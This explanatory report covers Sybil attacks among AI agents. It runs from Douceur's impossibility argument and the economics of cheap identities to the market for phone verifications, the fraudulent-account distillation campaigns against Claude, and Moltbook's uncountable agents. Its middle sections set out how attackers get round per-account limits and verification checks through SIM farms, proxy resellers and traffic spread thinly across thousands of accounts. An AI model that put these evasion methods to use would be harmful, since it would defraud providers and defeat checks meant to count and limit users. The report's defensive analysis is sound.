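# Identity and Sybil resistance among AI agents

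## The Sybil attack and why AI agents make it cheap

In a Sybil attack, one party controls many identities that a computer system treats as independent participants. An identity here is whatever the system counts as one participant, such as an account, a cryptographic key, a wallet address or a registry entry. Security researchers call each of the attacker's identities a Sybil, after the book *Sybil*, about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested the name, and *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by his colleague John Douceur, gave the problem its standard analysis.

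AI agents have made the attack much cheaper. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts over several steps, such as posting, buying or negotiating, without a person directing each one. One operator, meaning whoever runs the software, can run thousands of agents, each with its own account. By October 2026, blockchain-based markets held more than 550,000 registered agent identities, according to *AgentValve* (2026), but nobody can tell from that figure how many parties are behind them. Anyone who opens a platform or protocol to agents therefore has to work out how many parties are present, how to limit what each one takes, and who is responsible for any harm the agents cause.

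### What the attack breaks

A Sybil attack is easiest to see in a vote. If 40 members of an online group vote 25 to 15 in favour of a budget, an opponent with eleven spare accounts can defeat it by 26 to 25.

Reputation scores fail in much the same way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent that registers identities A, B and C and uses them to report good dealings with its own identity D. A buyer's agent that looks up D then finds good reports from what appear to be three separate customers.

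Someone with many accounts can get around limits meant for one person. If a translation service gives every new account 100 free pages, a user with thirty accounts can translate 3,000 pages for free. One buyer can also take most of a scarce good this way. If a concert hall has 1,200 seats and a limit of two tickets per buyer, a reseller with 500 accounts can buy 1,000 tickets.

Agreement among agents is a newer target of Sybil attacks. If a firm asks five agents a question and accepts the majority answer, an outsider who secretly runs three of them can choose the answer. An attacker may not even need a majority. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which one persuasive adversarial agent in a debate among several cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

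### Keys, signatures and credentials

Many of these systems identify participants by cryptographic keys. A program can generate a pair of keys, which are long numbers, in a fraction of a second. The owner shares the public key with everyone but keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key made a signature, and nobody without the private key can forge one. Ordinary accounts on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly), use such keys. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single private key controls each account.

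A credential is a statement about the holder of a key, signed by an issuer other than the holder. The statement might be that the holder is over 18 or has passed a bank's identity check. Before accepting the credential, a website checks the issuer's signature and has the holder sign a new message to show that they have the key.

A signature shows that whoever signed today holds the same key as whoever signed yesterday, but it gives no evidence that two keys belong to two parties, since one party can generate a million key pairs. A credential can provide that evidence, but it is only as reliable as the issuer's checks.

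### Douceur's argument

Douceur asked whether participants could establish for themselves, without the issuer, that two identities belong to different entities. He was studying peer-to-peer systems, in which ordinary computers store one another's files or run one another's calculations. These systems keep copies of everything on several machines so that one hostile machine can do little damage. That protection fails if a single machine is posing as all the machines that hold the copies.

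His model favours the defender, so a defence that fails in it is unlikely to work on a real network. Every message reaches every participant within a known time, attackers cannot flood the network, and nobody can break the cryptography. "Correct" entities follow the rules and present one identity each, while "faulty" ones may do anything their resources allow. Participants have no physical link to one another and see only identities, the simplest of which is a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a public key.

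An entity can learn about others from a trusted agency, from its own tests, or from what other identities report. Douceur examines the last two sources when there is no trusted agency.

A direct test works only if it demands something that one entity could not do alone. The tester can require each identity to reply within a short interval, which uses up communication capacity. It can give each one a large block of incompressible data and later ask for random excerpts, which uses up storage. Or it can set a puzzle by picking a random number y and asking each identity to find numbers x and z such that the hash of x, y and z strung together ends in n zeros in binary. Only trial and error will find them, so the expected work doubles with each extra zero, while the tester can check an answer in one step.

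The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. If an attacker has ρ times the resources of that participant, it can pass ρ times over and present ρ identities. A server 1,000 times as powerful as the weakest phone the system admits can pose as 1,000 phones.

Even that limit holds only if the tester examines all identities at the same time. If newcomers take the test one after another, the attacker can pass as one identity, free its processor, and pass again as the next, for any number of identities. Testing storage partly solves this, because the tester can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data as long as an identity stays in the system. But the test data then permanently fills most of everyone's disk space.

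Vouching does no better. Take a rule that admits any newcomer for whom q accepted identities vouch. A gang of q attackers can then vouch for as many Sybils as it likes. A smaller number will do if they are strong: with q set at 3, one attacker with four times the minimum resources can pass enough direct tests to install three Sybils, and these admit the rest. (Later designs, which weigh who trusts whom instead of merely counting vouchers, try to limit this damage.)

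If honest participants run their tests at different times, an attacker with minimal resources can show one identity to one group of q participants, another to the next group, and so on. With 1,000 honest participants and q at 10, the attacker gets 100 identities, each vouched for by ten honest participants. A system built to tolerate 20% of identities being hostile can then tolerate only 0.2% of entities being hostile.

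So a system without an authority can resist Sybil attacks only if participants have nearly equal resources, all entities test all identities at the same time, and each newcomer has more vouchers than there are attackers in the whole system. Douceur concludes that no large system can assume or arrange these conditions, and that it needs a logically central authority to certify identities. The authority may be implicit. For example, a storage network that names each machine by its internet address relies on the bodies that assign addresses. If those bodies change how they assign them, the network can lose its protection even if its own code stays the same.

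Douceur's proofs show what fails without an authority, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that he offers no method for an authority to ensure one identity per entity. According to the survey, someone has to check by hand or in person in practice, and the authority must also discover and revoke lost and stolen identities. Douceur's first result also leaves room for a more modest aim, which is to limit the number of Sybils by making an attacker spend resources on each one. Bitcoin builds on this by allotting influence according to computing power, so it doesn't need to count participants.

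### The price of an identity

If a system cannot rule Sybils out, it can try to make them unprofitable. Let c be what one identity costs and v the value of what the system gives it. An attacker with N identities earns

N(v − c).

Each additional identity adds profit when v is larger than c, so the attacker wants as many as possible, but even one is a loss when c is larger.

Suppose an AI service gives each new account $5 of free credit, and an account costs 50 cents to set up, mostly for a phone number. An attacker who opens a thousand accounts gains 1,000 × ($5.00 − $0.50) = $4,500, and one who opens ten thousand gains $45,000. The service can make the attack unprofitable by raising the cost of an account to $6, so that the attacker loses $1,000 on a thousand accounts, or by cutting the free credit to 40 cents, so that the attacker loses $100.

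The formula is approximate. The value of each identity often falls as N grows, because the thousandth fake review adds less than the tenth. It rises if the attacker pays for an account once but collects the credit every month, since a $5 monthly credit brings in $60 over a year. The formula does not fit votes, because fake voters are worth nothing until there are enough of them to win. The attacker instead compares their total cost with the whole prize. If 200 honest voters all oppose a $10,000 grant, the applicant needs 201 Sybils, and buying them pays as long as each costs less than about $49.75. A price just high enough to protect a single $5 credit would therefore not protect this vote.

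Raising c has a cost of its own, because honest users pay it as well.

### Cheap names and whitewashing

Someone can also profit from new identities while holding only one at a time, by dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again with a new one. This is called whitewashing. Feldman and Chuang examined it for strategies based on reward and punishment, including tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat is not stable against whitewashers unless a new identity costs enough.

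In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much free names harm everyone else. In their model, a large population plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with players paired at random each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get 0 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. Newcomers replace a fraction α of the players each round. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but not who is using it.

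With permanent names, cooperation is easy to sustain. Players welcome newcomers and, for one round, punish anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. The average payoff is then 1, the maximum. This fails when names are free, because a player can defect, collect 2, and return as a newcomer whom everyone welcomes. A harsher rule, under which everyone defects forever after a single defection, restores cooperation in theory, but in practice one malicious player or one accidental defection ends cooperation for everyone.

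Friedman and Resnick call the convention that survives "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate, and established players defect against them some of the time. This makes a good name worth keeping, because anyone who gives it up is treated as a newcomer again. The average payoff falls to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each round. The payoff is about 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave and about 0.86 if a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick prove that, for α below 0.3, no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where players make occasional mistakes.

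Honest newcomers bear the loss because nobody can tell them from cheats who have returned under new identities. In Friedman and Resnick's example of strangers trading playing cards online, the trader without a record had to mail the card first and hope the other trader would send one back. The loss also grows with turnover, which is a problem for agents that an operator starts for one task and then shuts down.

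An entry fee would make the dues explicit and let everyone trust newcomers at once, but it would burden poor players more than rich ones. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which a fee matters only a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones, and α is 0.1, so that a player stays ten rounds on average. One defection gains 1, so the fee must exceed 100 to deter a wealthy cheat. A poor player, who can expect to earn about 10 in a lifetime of cooperation, would not pay that fee and so stays away. They also mention bonds, which a player forfeits for misconduct, but these need a central authority to judge the misconduct.

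They propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each person at most one for each community, and cannot link it to the person afterwards. This relies on a blind signature, which they compare to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary checks who is asking and signs the outside, but never sees the pseudonym that receives the signature. People may still use throwaway names, but others distrust those names, so in equilibrium nobody uses them. This restores full cooperation without excluding the poor. The scheme still needs a central authority of the kind Douceur described, because the intermediary must be able to tell one person from another.

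### What AI agents change

None of these results depends on AI. Agents lower c, and they make it less clear what a system should count as one participant.

For two decades the usual barrier to mass registration was the CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. In Douceur's terms it was an unusually good resource test, because it required human attention, which people have in roughly equal amounts and can't give to a thousand accounts at once. Attention no longer limits registration in this way, because AI models that handle images as well as text show little sign of struggling with distorted letters or picture grids, as *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) notes. Writing style is also no longer a useful clue that many accounts have the same owner. A person who runs fifty accounts tends to repeat phrases and keep regular hours, but a model can write for each account in a different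 voice at any time of day.

One model can also run many identities in parallel. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites Kimi K2.5, whose developer advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents working on a single task. Arbel and colleagues write that starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. That figure is more rhetorical than measured, but starting an instance is clearly easier.

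Sites can no longer simply block all software, because much of it visits for legitimate reasons and blocking it would turn away customers. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* reports that automated traffic makes up about 57% of web requests, according to Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that sites want some bots and don't want some humans, and that an assistant that books concert tickets is not meaningfully different from the person who would otherwise have booked them.

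A system that counts people has a clear unit to count, but one that counts AI agents may not. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who lets an assistant fix a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents, and one of them gets into a defence contractor's network. The assistant and its copies share the same weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but each has its own task and memory, so it isn't obvious whether they are one agent or eighteen. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises the same difficulty for systems that operators can transmit, clone or fork. Counting machines does not help, since one machine may run several models.

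One person can also legitimately run several agents, such as one for shopping, one for a calendar and one for work. A rule of one identity per agent would be hard to define, and limiting each person to one agent would forbid ordinary use. Most systems that need a count will have to count the people or firms behind the agents. There may be far fewer of them than agents, as on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

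### Counting, limiting and holding to account

Sybil resistance serves three purposes. A vote requires a count of independent parties, but not their names. A free service needs to limit use, but can tolerate a few people claiming their allowance twice if the total stays affordable. A fraud victim needs someone who can pay, however many agents took part. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, lists three corresponding threats: a swarm of individually valid identities, a mass of agents that uses up storage and bandwidth, and an owner who disowns what an agent did.

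Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. A company that signs every request from its 10,000 agents is easy to hold accountable, but it could still win a poll that gives each agent a vote. An anonymous credential that each person can obtain only once would make the poll fair, but a fraud victim couldn't use it to find out whom to sue.

Cloudflare says a system can have only two of three properties: "decentralized, anonymous, accountable". The web is decentralised and anonymous by default, so a client that a site has blocked can return with a new account and a clean reputation. Logging in through a large provider adds accountability but reveals the user's activity to that provider. Combining anonymity with accountability probably requires rules and someone to enforce them, and Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that achieves both for the same actor. This is a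 practitioner's rule of thumb and isn't proven, as Douceur's result is, but the two are consistent. Cloudflare proposes that operators of large crawlers sign their requests, while people and their assistants use anonymous tokens that limit how much they can request.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that could make AI agents accountable. "Thin" identity ties each action of an AI to a human. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agent itself, for instance by taking its assets. They consider thin identity insufficient because owners cannot foresee or watch everything their agents do. Other legal scholars, including Jack Balkin, hold that the only question for the law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. A platform that wants compensation for a fraud can rely on thin identity if it can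 find the owner and the owner can pay.

### Four remedies

Proof of personhood is evidence that an identity belongs to a living person who holds no other identity in the same system. Its most direct use is counting distinct people. For an AI agent, the proof has to come from a person behind it.

An agent registry assigns agents lasting identifiers and records facts about them, such as an owner or past ratings, for others to consult. But if registration is open and cheap, one party can fill the registry with Sybils.

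A stake is money a participant deposits and can lose, in part or in full, for misconduct. It raises the price of each identity and may be used to compensate victims, but someone has to decide what counts as misconduct.

Binding ties an agent to a responsible party, the person or organisation that answers for its actions and who may not be its operator. For instance, *Binding Agent ID* (2025) requires an identity check on a legal entity before its agents can join. The check adds a real-world cost and identifies someone to pursue if they misbehave.

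Personhood credentials and binding both need an issuer that others trust, and agents largely lack one. Reid and colleagues find the technical standards mature but see no single party with the standing or funding to fill this role. They compare the gap to the one that Let's Encrypt, a free and automated certificate authority, filled for secure websites.

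## What fake accounts cost on platforms built for people

Many platforms ask a new user for a phone number, text it a code, and open the account only if the user enters the code. The check relies on different numbers belonging to different people. In The Jerusalem Post, Samuel Woolley, a University of Pittsburgh academic, calls it a "central standard for vetting" online accounts.

AI companies use phone verification too. Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, a help page for its AI model Claude, requires a number from a country where Anthropic offers Claude, excludes landlines and internet-phone numbers, and lets each number verify at most three accounts. OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* sets the same maximum. Someone who wants to verify 24,000 Claude accounts this way therefore needs at least 8,000 phone numbers, and a market supplies them.

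### The market for verifications

Sellers run "SIM farms", which hold thousands of SIM cards. A customer rents a number just long enough to receive one verification code. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, large sellers take bulk orders and offer customer support, while small ones resell accounts or build them up by hand. One SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. A seller recovers the cost of the card on apps in high demand, such as Facebook and Telegram, then profits by selling the same number for less popular ones.

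One SIM card can therefore pass the test for many accounts, one after another, which is the weakness Douceur found in tests that aren't run simultaneously. India's government has tried to fix this by requiring WhatsApp and similar services to keep each account tied to a SIM card, which would make the test continuous. Commsrisk, a trade site, reports that WhatsApp then banned about 30% fewer Indian accounts a month in February and March 2026 than in the previous three months. The site credits the new rule because it knows of no other change at the time. The drop is some evidence that the rule reduced fake accounts, but it could also mean that WhatsApp was catching fewer of them.

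### Measuring the price

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index has tracked what these sellers charge since July 2024. Its team found seventeen sellers, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. Four of these supply the price index at any one time, with others in reserve. According to the index's *Methodology*, a script collects the price and the number of verifications available for each platform and country. At launch, the index covered 198 countries and regions and 546 platforms, including social networks, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and OpenAI. The averages give more weight to prices with more stock behind them, so they reflect what sellers offer rather than what customers buy.

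*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper that Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and their colleagues published in *Science* in late 2025, analyses data from 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025. Verifying a fake account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and 8 cents in Russia. Prices in the United States and Britain were much closer to Russia's than to Japan's.

These prices can be used as c, the cost of an account, in the formula N(v − c). In the earlier example of a service that gives each new account $5 of credit, an attacker could open 1,000 accounts and pay only for the phone checks.

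| Country of the number | Average price | Cost of 1,000 | Profit on 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 | $70 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 | $1,760 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 | $4,740 |
| Britain | $0.10 | $100 | $4,900 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 | $4,920 |

An attacker using Japanese numbers barely breaks even. But attackers can choose the country, so a platform's protection depends on the cheapest country whose numbers it accepts. Few international services could turn away American or British customers. Action by one government has a similar limit. After Russia banned registering accounts on someone else's behalf, sellers suspended Russian numbers in September 2025, but those operating from Russia kept selling other countries' numbers.

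An account costs more than the table shows because some verifications fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. At 26 cents per verification and with no refunds, a 21% success rate raises the cost to about $1.24 per working account and reduces the profit on 1,000 accounts to about $3,760. An attacker may also need email addresses, payment cards and internet connections that do not reveal a common origin.

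A seller can earn money from the same fake account many times. Dek and colleagues found in 2022 that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical social media post, or roughly 5 cents each. At that price, two comments cover the cost of a ten-cent verification.

### Why prices differ

The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. A platform in those countries benefits from a check that someone else has already made, as the storage network does in Douceur's example.

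The kind of number matters as well. Businesses can buy virtual numbers by the thousand, but these often carry data that identifies them as virtual, and many platforms refuse them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary carrier is much harder to tell from a normal customer's. Dek says high-quality verifications require large banks of phones, which cost more to run.

Prices also vary between platforms. Verifications were cheapest for Meta, Grindr and Shopify, at a global average of 8 cents. X and Instagram cost 10 cents, TikTok and LinkedIn 11 cents, and Amazon 12 cents. Telegram averaged 89 cents and WhatsApp $1.02. In 2024, researchers uncovered a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. At the average price for X, the phone checks for the whole network would have cost about $114.

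Roozenbeek suggests in The Jerusalem Post that messaging apps may vet new users more strictly, and describes X as "quite lax". WhatsApp told the newspaper that it also screens users by technical and behavioural signals. An older study made with Google's cooperation, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, supports the link between strictness and price. Over ten months its researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and examined a random sample of 300,000 more. Prices fell by 30 to 40% while sellers exploited free internet-phone numbers and short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia, and stayed low until Google began to penalise verifications from the carriers that sellers abused most.

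### Prices before elections

Dek, Roozenbeek and colleagues also looked at eight social media platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of a verification rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. They found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram.

Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp users can see one another's phone numbers. A campaign aimed at voters in one country needs local numbers to look genuine, which raises demand for accounts registered in that country. On Facebook, most readers won't notice that an account posting about an American election was registered with a Russian number, so the buyer can use accounts from any country.

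The pattern fits that account, but it is indirect evidence of influence campaigns. Prices also rise when supply shrinks, for instance if platforms or carriers become stricter before a vote. The increase would hardly deter anyone, since 15% of WhatsApp's average price is about 15 cents, or $150 for a thousand accounts.

### What a price cannot show

A price measures how hard it is to get one more account. It does not measure how many fake accounts exist, since the market could double in size at the same price if supply and demand grew together. Stock figures don't measure this either, because they count verifications that nobody has bought yet. After a sale, the verification may fail, the platform may ban the account within a day, or the buyer may use the account for years. Some operators of fake accounts never buy in this market. Dek notes that governments often rely on their own infrastructure,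 though he suspects they outsource some of the work to smaller sellers.

Police seizures are a rare source of figures on fake accounts. ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* (2025) describes raids on a network that rented out SIM cards to criminals. Officers arrested seven people and seized 1,200 devices holding more than 40,000 active cards. The 49 million accounts work out to over 1,200 per seized card, although the network had probably used and discarded many other cards. The total also does not show how many of the accounts were still working.

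NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, has bought fake engagement every year since 2019 for posts created for the purpose, to measure how much of it platforms detect and remove. Its sixth test found that commercial manipulation was still widely available.

### 24,000 accounts against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Laboratories routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China.

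The laboratories used proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each. A limit on each account does little against traffic spread this thinly, because N accounts with a limit of L can make N × L requests between them. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, which gives the company's limits as of December 2026, shows how far 670 is from a suspicious number. The lowest standard tier allows between 1,000 and 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the model, so a customer on it could send 670 short requests in under a minute. (New customers may start with lower limits, partly as a defence against fraud, and the limits during the campaigns may have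 been different.)

Anthropic could not have solved the problem by lowering the limit. If the average account made its 670 exchanges over thirty days, it made about 22 a day, and a programmer using Claude to write software can easily need more than that. A limit that halved what each account could do would have taken half the allowance from honest customers too. The laboratories would have needed another 24,000 accounts, and the phone checks for these would have cost $6,240 at the average American price.

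The companies varied widely around this average. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which implies an average of at least 3,400 exchanges per account.

Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts. A single request for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts stand out. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic identified the laboratories using IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In effect, the company was working out after the fact how many independent parties its accounts represented.

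None of the three firms had responded publicly or to the press when TechInformed reported the accusations. China's Ministry of Commerce later denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET. Anthropic competes with these firms and used its statement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in the matter. Its statement gives totals and describes the evidence but does not include the underlying records. American security agencies later made similar accusations, alleging in September 2026 that Chinese companies were routing millions of requests across different accounts and platforms, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of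 U.S. AI models*. China rejected these accusations too but did not answer the allegations against each company, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

### Larger campaigns and stricter checks

The attacks continued after the February disclosure. In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). By September, Anthropic had raised the figure to 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

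Moonshot spread its requests much more thinly, sending almost 300,000 in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. A limit low enough to stop that would be too low for ordinary customers to accept.

One account can also serve several parties. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and Anthropic found a reseller using another account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. Counting accounts therefore sometimes overstates the number of parties and sometimes understates it.

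Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one by one. It can also require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. This check makes accounts harder to keep mainly for people who have already attracted suspicion, so most honest customers avoid it. But it works only if Anthropic detects the abuse first and the identity belongs to the person using the account. The proxy services often use access keys stolen from legitimate companies, and Anthropic reports that MiniMax set up a shell company with no obvious link to itself to run its own proxy service.

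## Moltbook, a social network that could not count its agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and was advertising 1.5 million agents within days. Registering an agent was free, whereas even a weak phone check makes a fake account cost a few cents.

Moltbook resembles Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment and vote on one another's posts, and earn a score called karma from upvotes. People can read the site, but its rules allow only agents to write on it. Many early agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives an AI model a memory, access to its user's computer and a schedule for acting. They discussed machine consciousness, announced a religion based on crustaceans and declared humanity obsolete, which made Moltbook world news.

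### Registering and claiming an agent

Users joined by sending their agent a link to a page of instructions, as the programmer Simon Willison described at the time. The agent then sent Moltbook a name and a description and got back an API key, a secret string that it had to include in later requests. It also got a link to pass on to its owner, who claimed the agent by posting a code from an account on X.

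Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) allowed each X account to claim one agent, so a person with ten X accounts could claim ten agents. The phone checks for ten X accounts cost about a dollar at the average price the Cambridge researchers found. The limit also applied only to claimed agents. An agent received its key as soon as it registered, whether or not anyone claimed it, so unclaimed agents could add to the total without limit.

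### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

On 31 January, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, discovered that anyone could read and alter Moltbook's database. They alerted the site, which fixed the flaw within hours. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 owners. Moltbook had no limit on how fast one person could register agents, and no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI model, a simple script or a person typing. Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, said he could register a million agents in minutes (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*).

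For anyone with a script, c in the formula N(v − c) was therefore close to zero, so an extra agent was worth registering if it brought any benefit.

Dividing 1.5 million by 17,000 gives an average of 88 agents per owner, but that is a poor estimate of how many a typical owner had. Nagli reported that his OpenClaw agent had registered 500,000 accounts. If the total includes all of them, the other owners averaged about 59, and a few more people with scripts could account for most of the remaining agents. The average would also be 88 if ten people had 148,000 agents each and the other 16,990 had one each.

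The figure of 17,000 owners is also not a reliable count of people, because each owner in the database was an X account and one person can have several. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) identified 18,651 X accounts that owned agents and found that 31% of them had no followers. Some probably belonged to newcomers who joined X just to claim an agent, but others may have been spare accounts of people who already had one. The figure could also miss people, since someone who registered 100,000 agents and claimed none of them would not appear among the owners. If Moltbook had enforced its rule of one agent per X account, 17,000 accounts could have claimed only 17,000 agents, leaving nearly all of the 1.5 million without a recorded owner.

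Most registered agents never wrote anything. *When Agents Talk*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), found that about 39,500 accounts wrote the posts from the first seventeen days. Li found 55,932 agents that had posted or commented in the first fourteen days. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, by Garcia and colleagues (2026), later counted about 185,000 active agents, an eighth of the number registered, in a much larger collection of over 4 million posts.

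### Judging autonomy by timing

Li studied 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments to find out how many of these agents were acting on their own and how many had a person telling them what to post.

Li's method relies on OpenClaw's schedule, known as the heartbeat. Following Moltbook's instructions, an agent woke at intervals of four hours or more, read the site, decided whether to post and went dormant. Because a person can tell an agent to post at any time, Li took regular gaps between an agent's posts as a sign of autonomy and irregular gaps as a sign of human prompting.

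The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Suppose one agent's posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart. The average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.18. A second agent's posts are half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours apart. The average gap is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 5.8 hours, so the coefficient is about 1.4. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, so the first agent would count as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

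Only 9,838 agents had the five posts that Li required. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six themes that made the site famous, including consciousness and the crustacean religion, to the first agent that raised each. None of those agents was clearly autonomous, although Li could not classify two by timing.

Irregular timing is only indirect evidence of a human, because an agent can post irregularly without human prompting. If an agent wakes every four hours and has a 10% chance of posting each time, the coefficient of variation of its posting intervals is √(1 − 0.1), or about 0.95, in the long run, and can easily exceed 1 by chance over a handful of posts. Conversely, a script that publishes the same advertisement every four hours has a coefficient of zero, so it would count as an autonomous agent even though it uses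 no AI model.

The site's shutdown may also have distorted the results. Moltbook went offline after the breach, for 44 hours according to Li. An agent that posted every four hours except during the shutdown, with 20 four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap, would have a coefficient of about 1.4 and would count as human-influenced. Li excluded gaps shorter than a second but describes no correction for the shutdown. When Li measured shorter periods separately, the autonomous share was 9.2% just before the shutdown and 47.9% just after it, so the overall figure of 15.3% depends heavily on the period chosen.

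### Which agents came back first

Li also used the shutdown as the main test of the method. Moltbook had cancelled every agent's credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and Li expected human-influenced and autonomous agents to return at different times. The test mattered because Li's other checks had not supported the classification. Neither the content of an agent's posts nor its owner's X profile was significantly associated with the agent's timing.

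Li gives conflicting accounts of the result. In one, human-influenced agents returned first, based on the irregular timing of 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours. In the other, scheduled agents resumed before people did because they needed no manual reconfiguration. This second account also contradicts the statement that Moltbook had reset every agent's credentials. The 87.7% figure may be partly a product of the shutdown, because agents that posted both before and after it had a very long gap in their records, which raised their coefficients. Agents that never came back had no such gap.

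The dates conflict too. Li's methods section says the shutdown began at 17:35 UTC on 31 January and ended at 13:25 on 3 February, about 68 hours later. It probably began a day later than that, since this would make it 44 hours long and 10a Labs recorded posts as late as 20:53 on 31 January. But Li also gives the earlier time as the cut-off between posts made before and after the breach. If the analysis used that time, a day of posts is in the wrong group.

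Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure, relying heavily on AI tools, and having no posts of known origin to test the method on. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) provide some separate evidence that people were closely involved. In *Agents in the Wild*, they found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and inferred that people ran most agents interactively. But an agent running unattended on a laptop would show the same pattern if its owner switched the laptop off at night.

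Even a perfect version of Li's method would not count independent parties. A single operator could leave a thousand agents running on a schedule, and all of them would correctly count as autonomous. Finding that operator requires evidence linking the accounts.

### Looking for a shared controller

Li's best candidates for accounts run by one person are EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Together they wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those Li collected for the period up to 5 February. On 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and about three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Li concludes that one person ran all four from a script that went through new posts in order.

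A gap of 12 seconds is less unusual on Moltbook than it would be among people. Zhang and colleagues found that the median time to a post's first comment was 16 seconds, and unrelated programs that watch the same list of new posts will often comment within seconds of one another. But the four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to reach a post, and it is harder to see why independent programs would all wait that long and then comment at nearly the same time. Also, 99.8% of the four accounts' comments with a usable date came on a single day, 5 February.

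However, the four accounts' comments were more varied in wording than those of ordinary agents, which Li accepts as evidence against a single operator. This evidence is weak because one person can have a model write in many styles. The timing makes a shared script likely, but several people could have used the same one.

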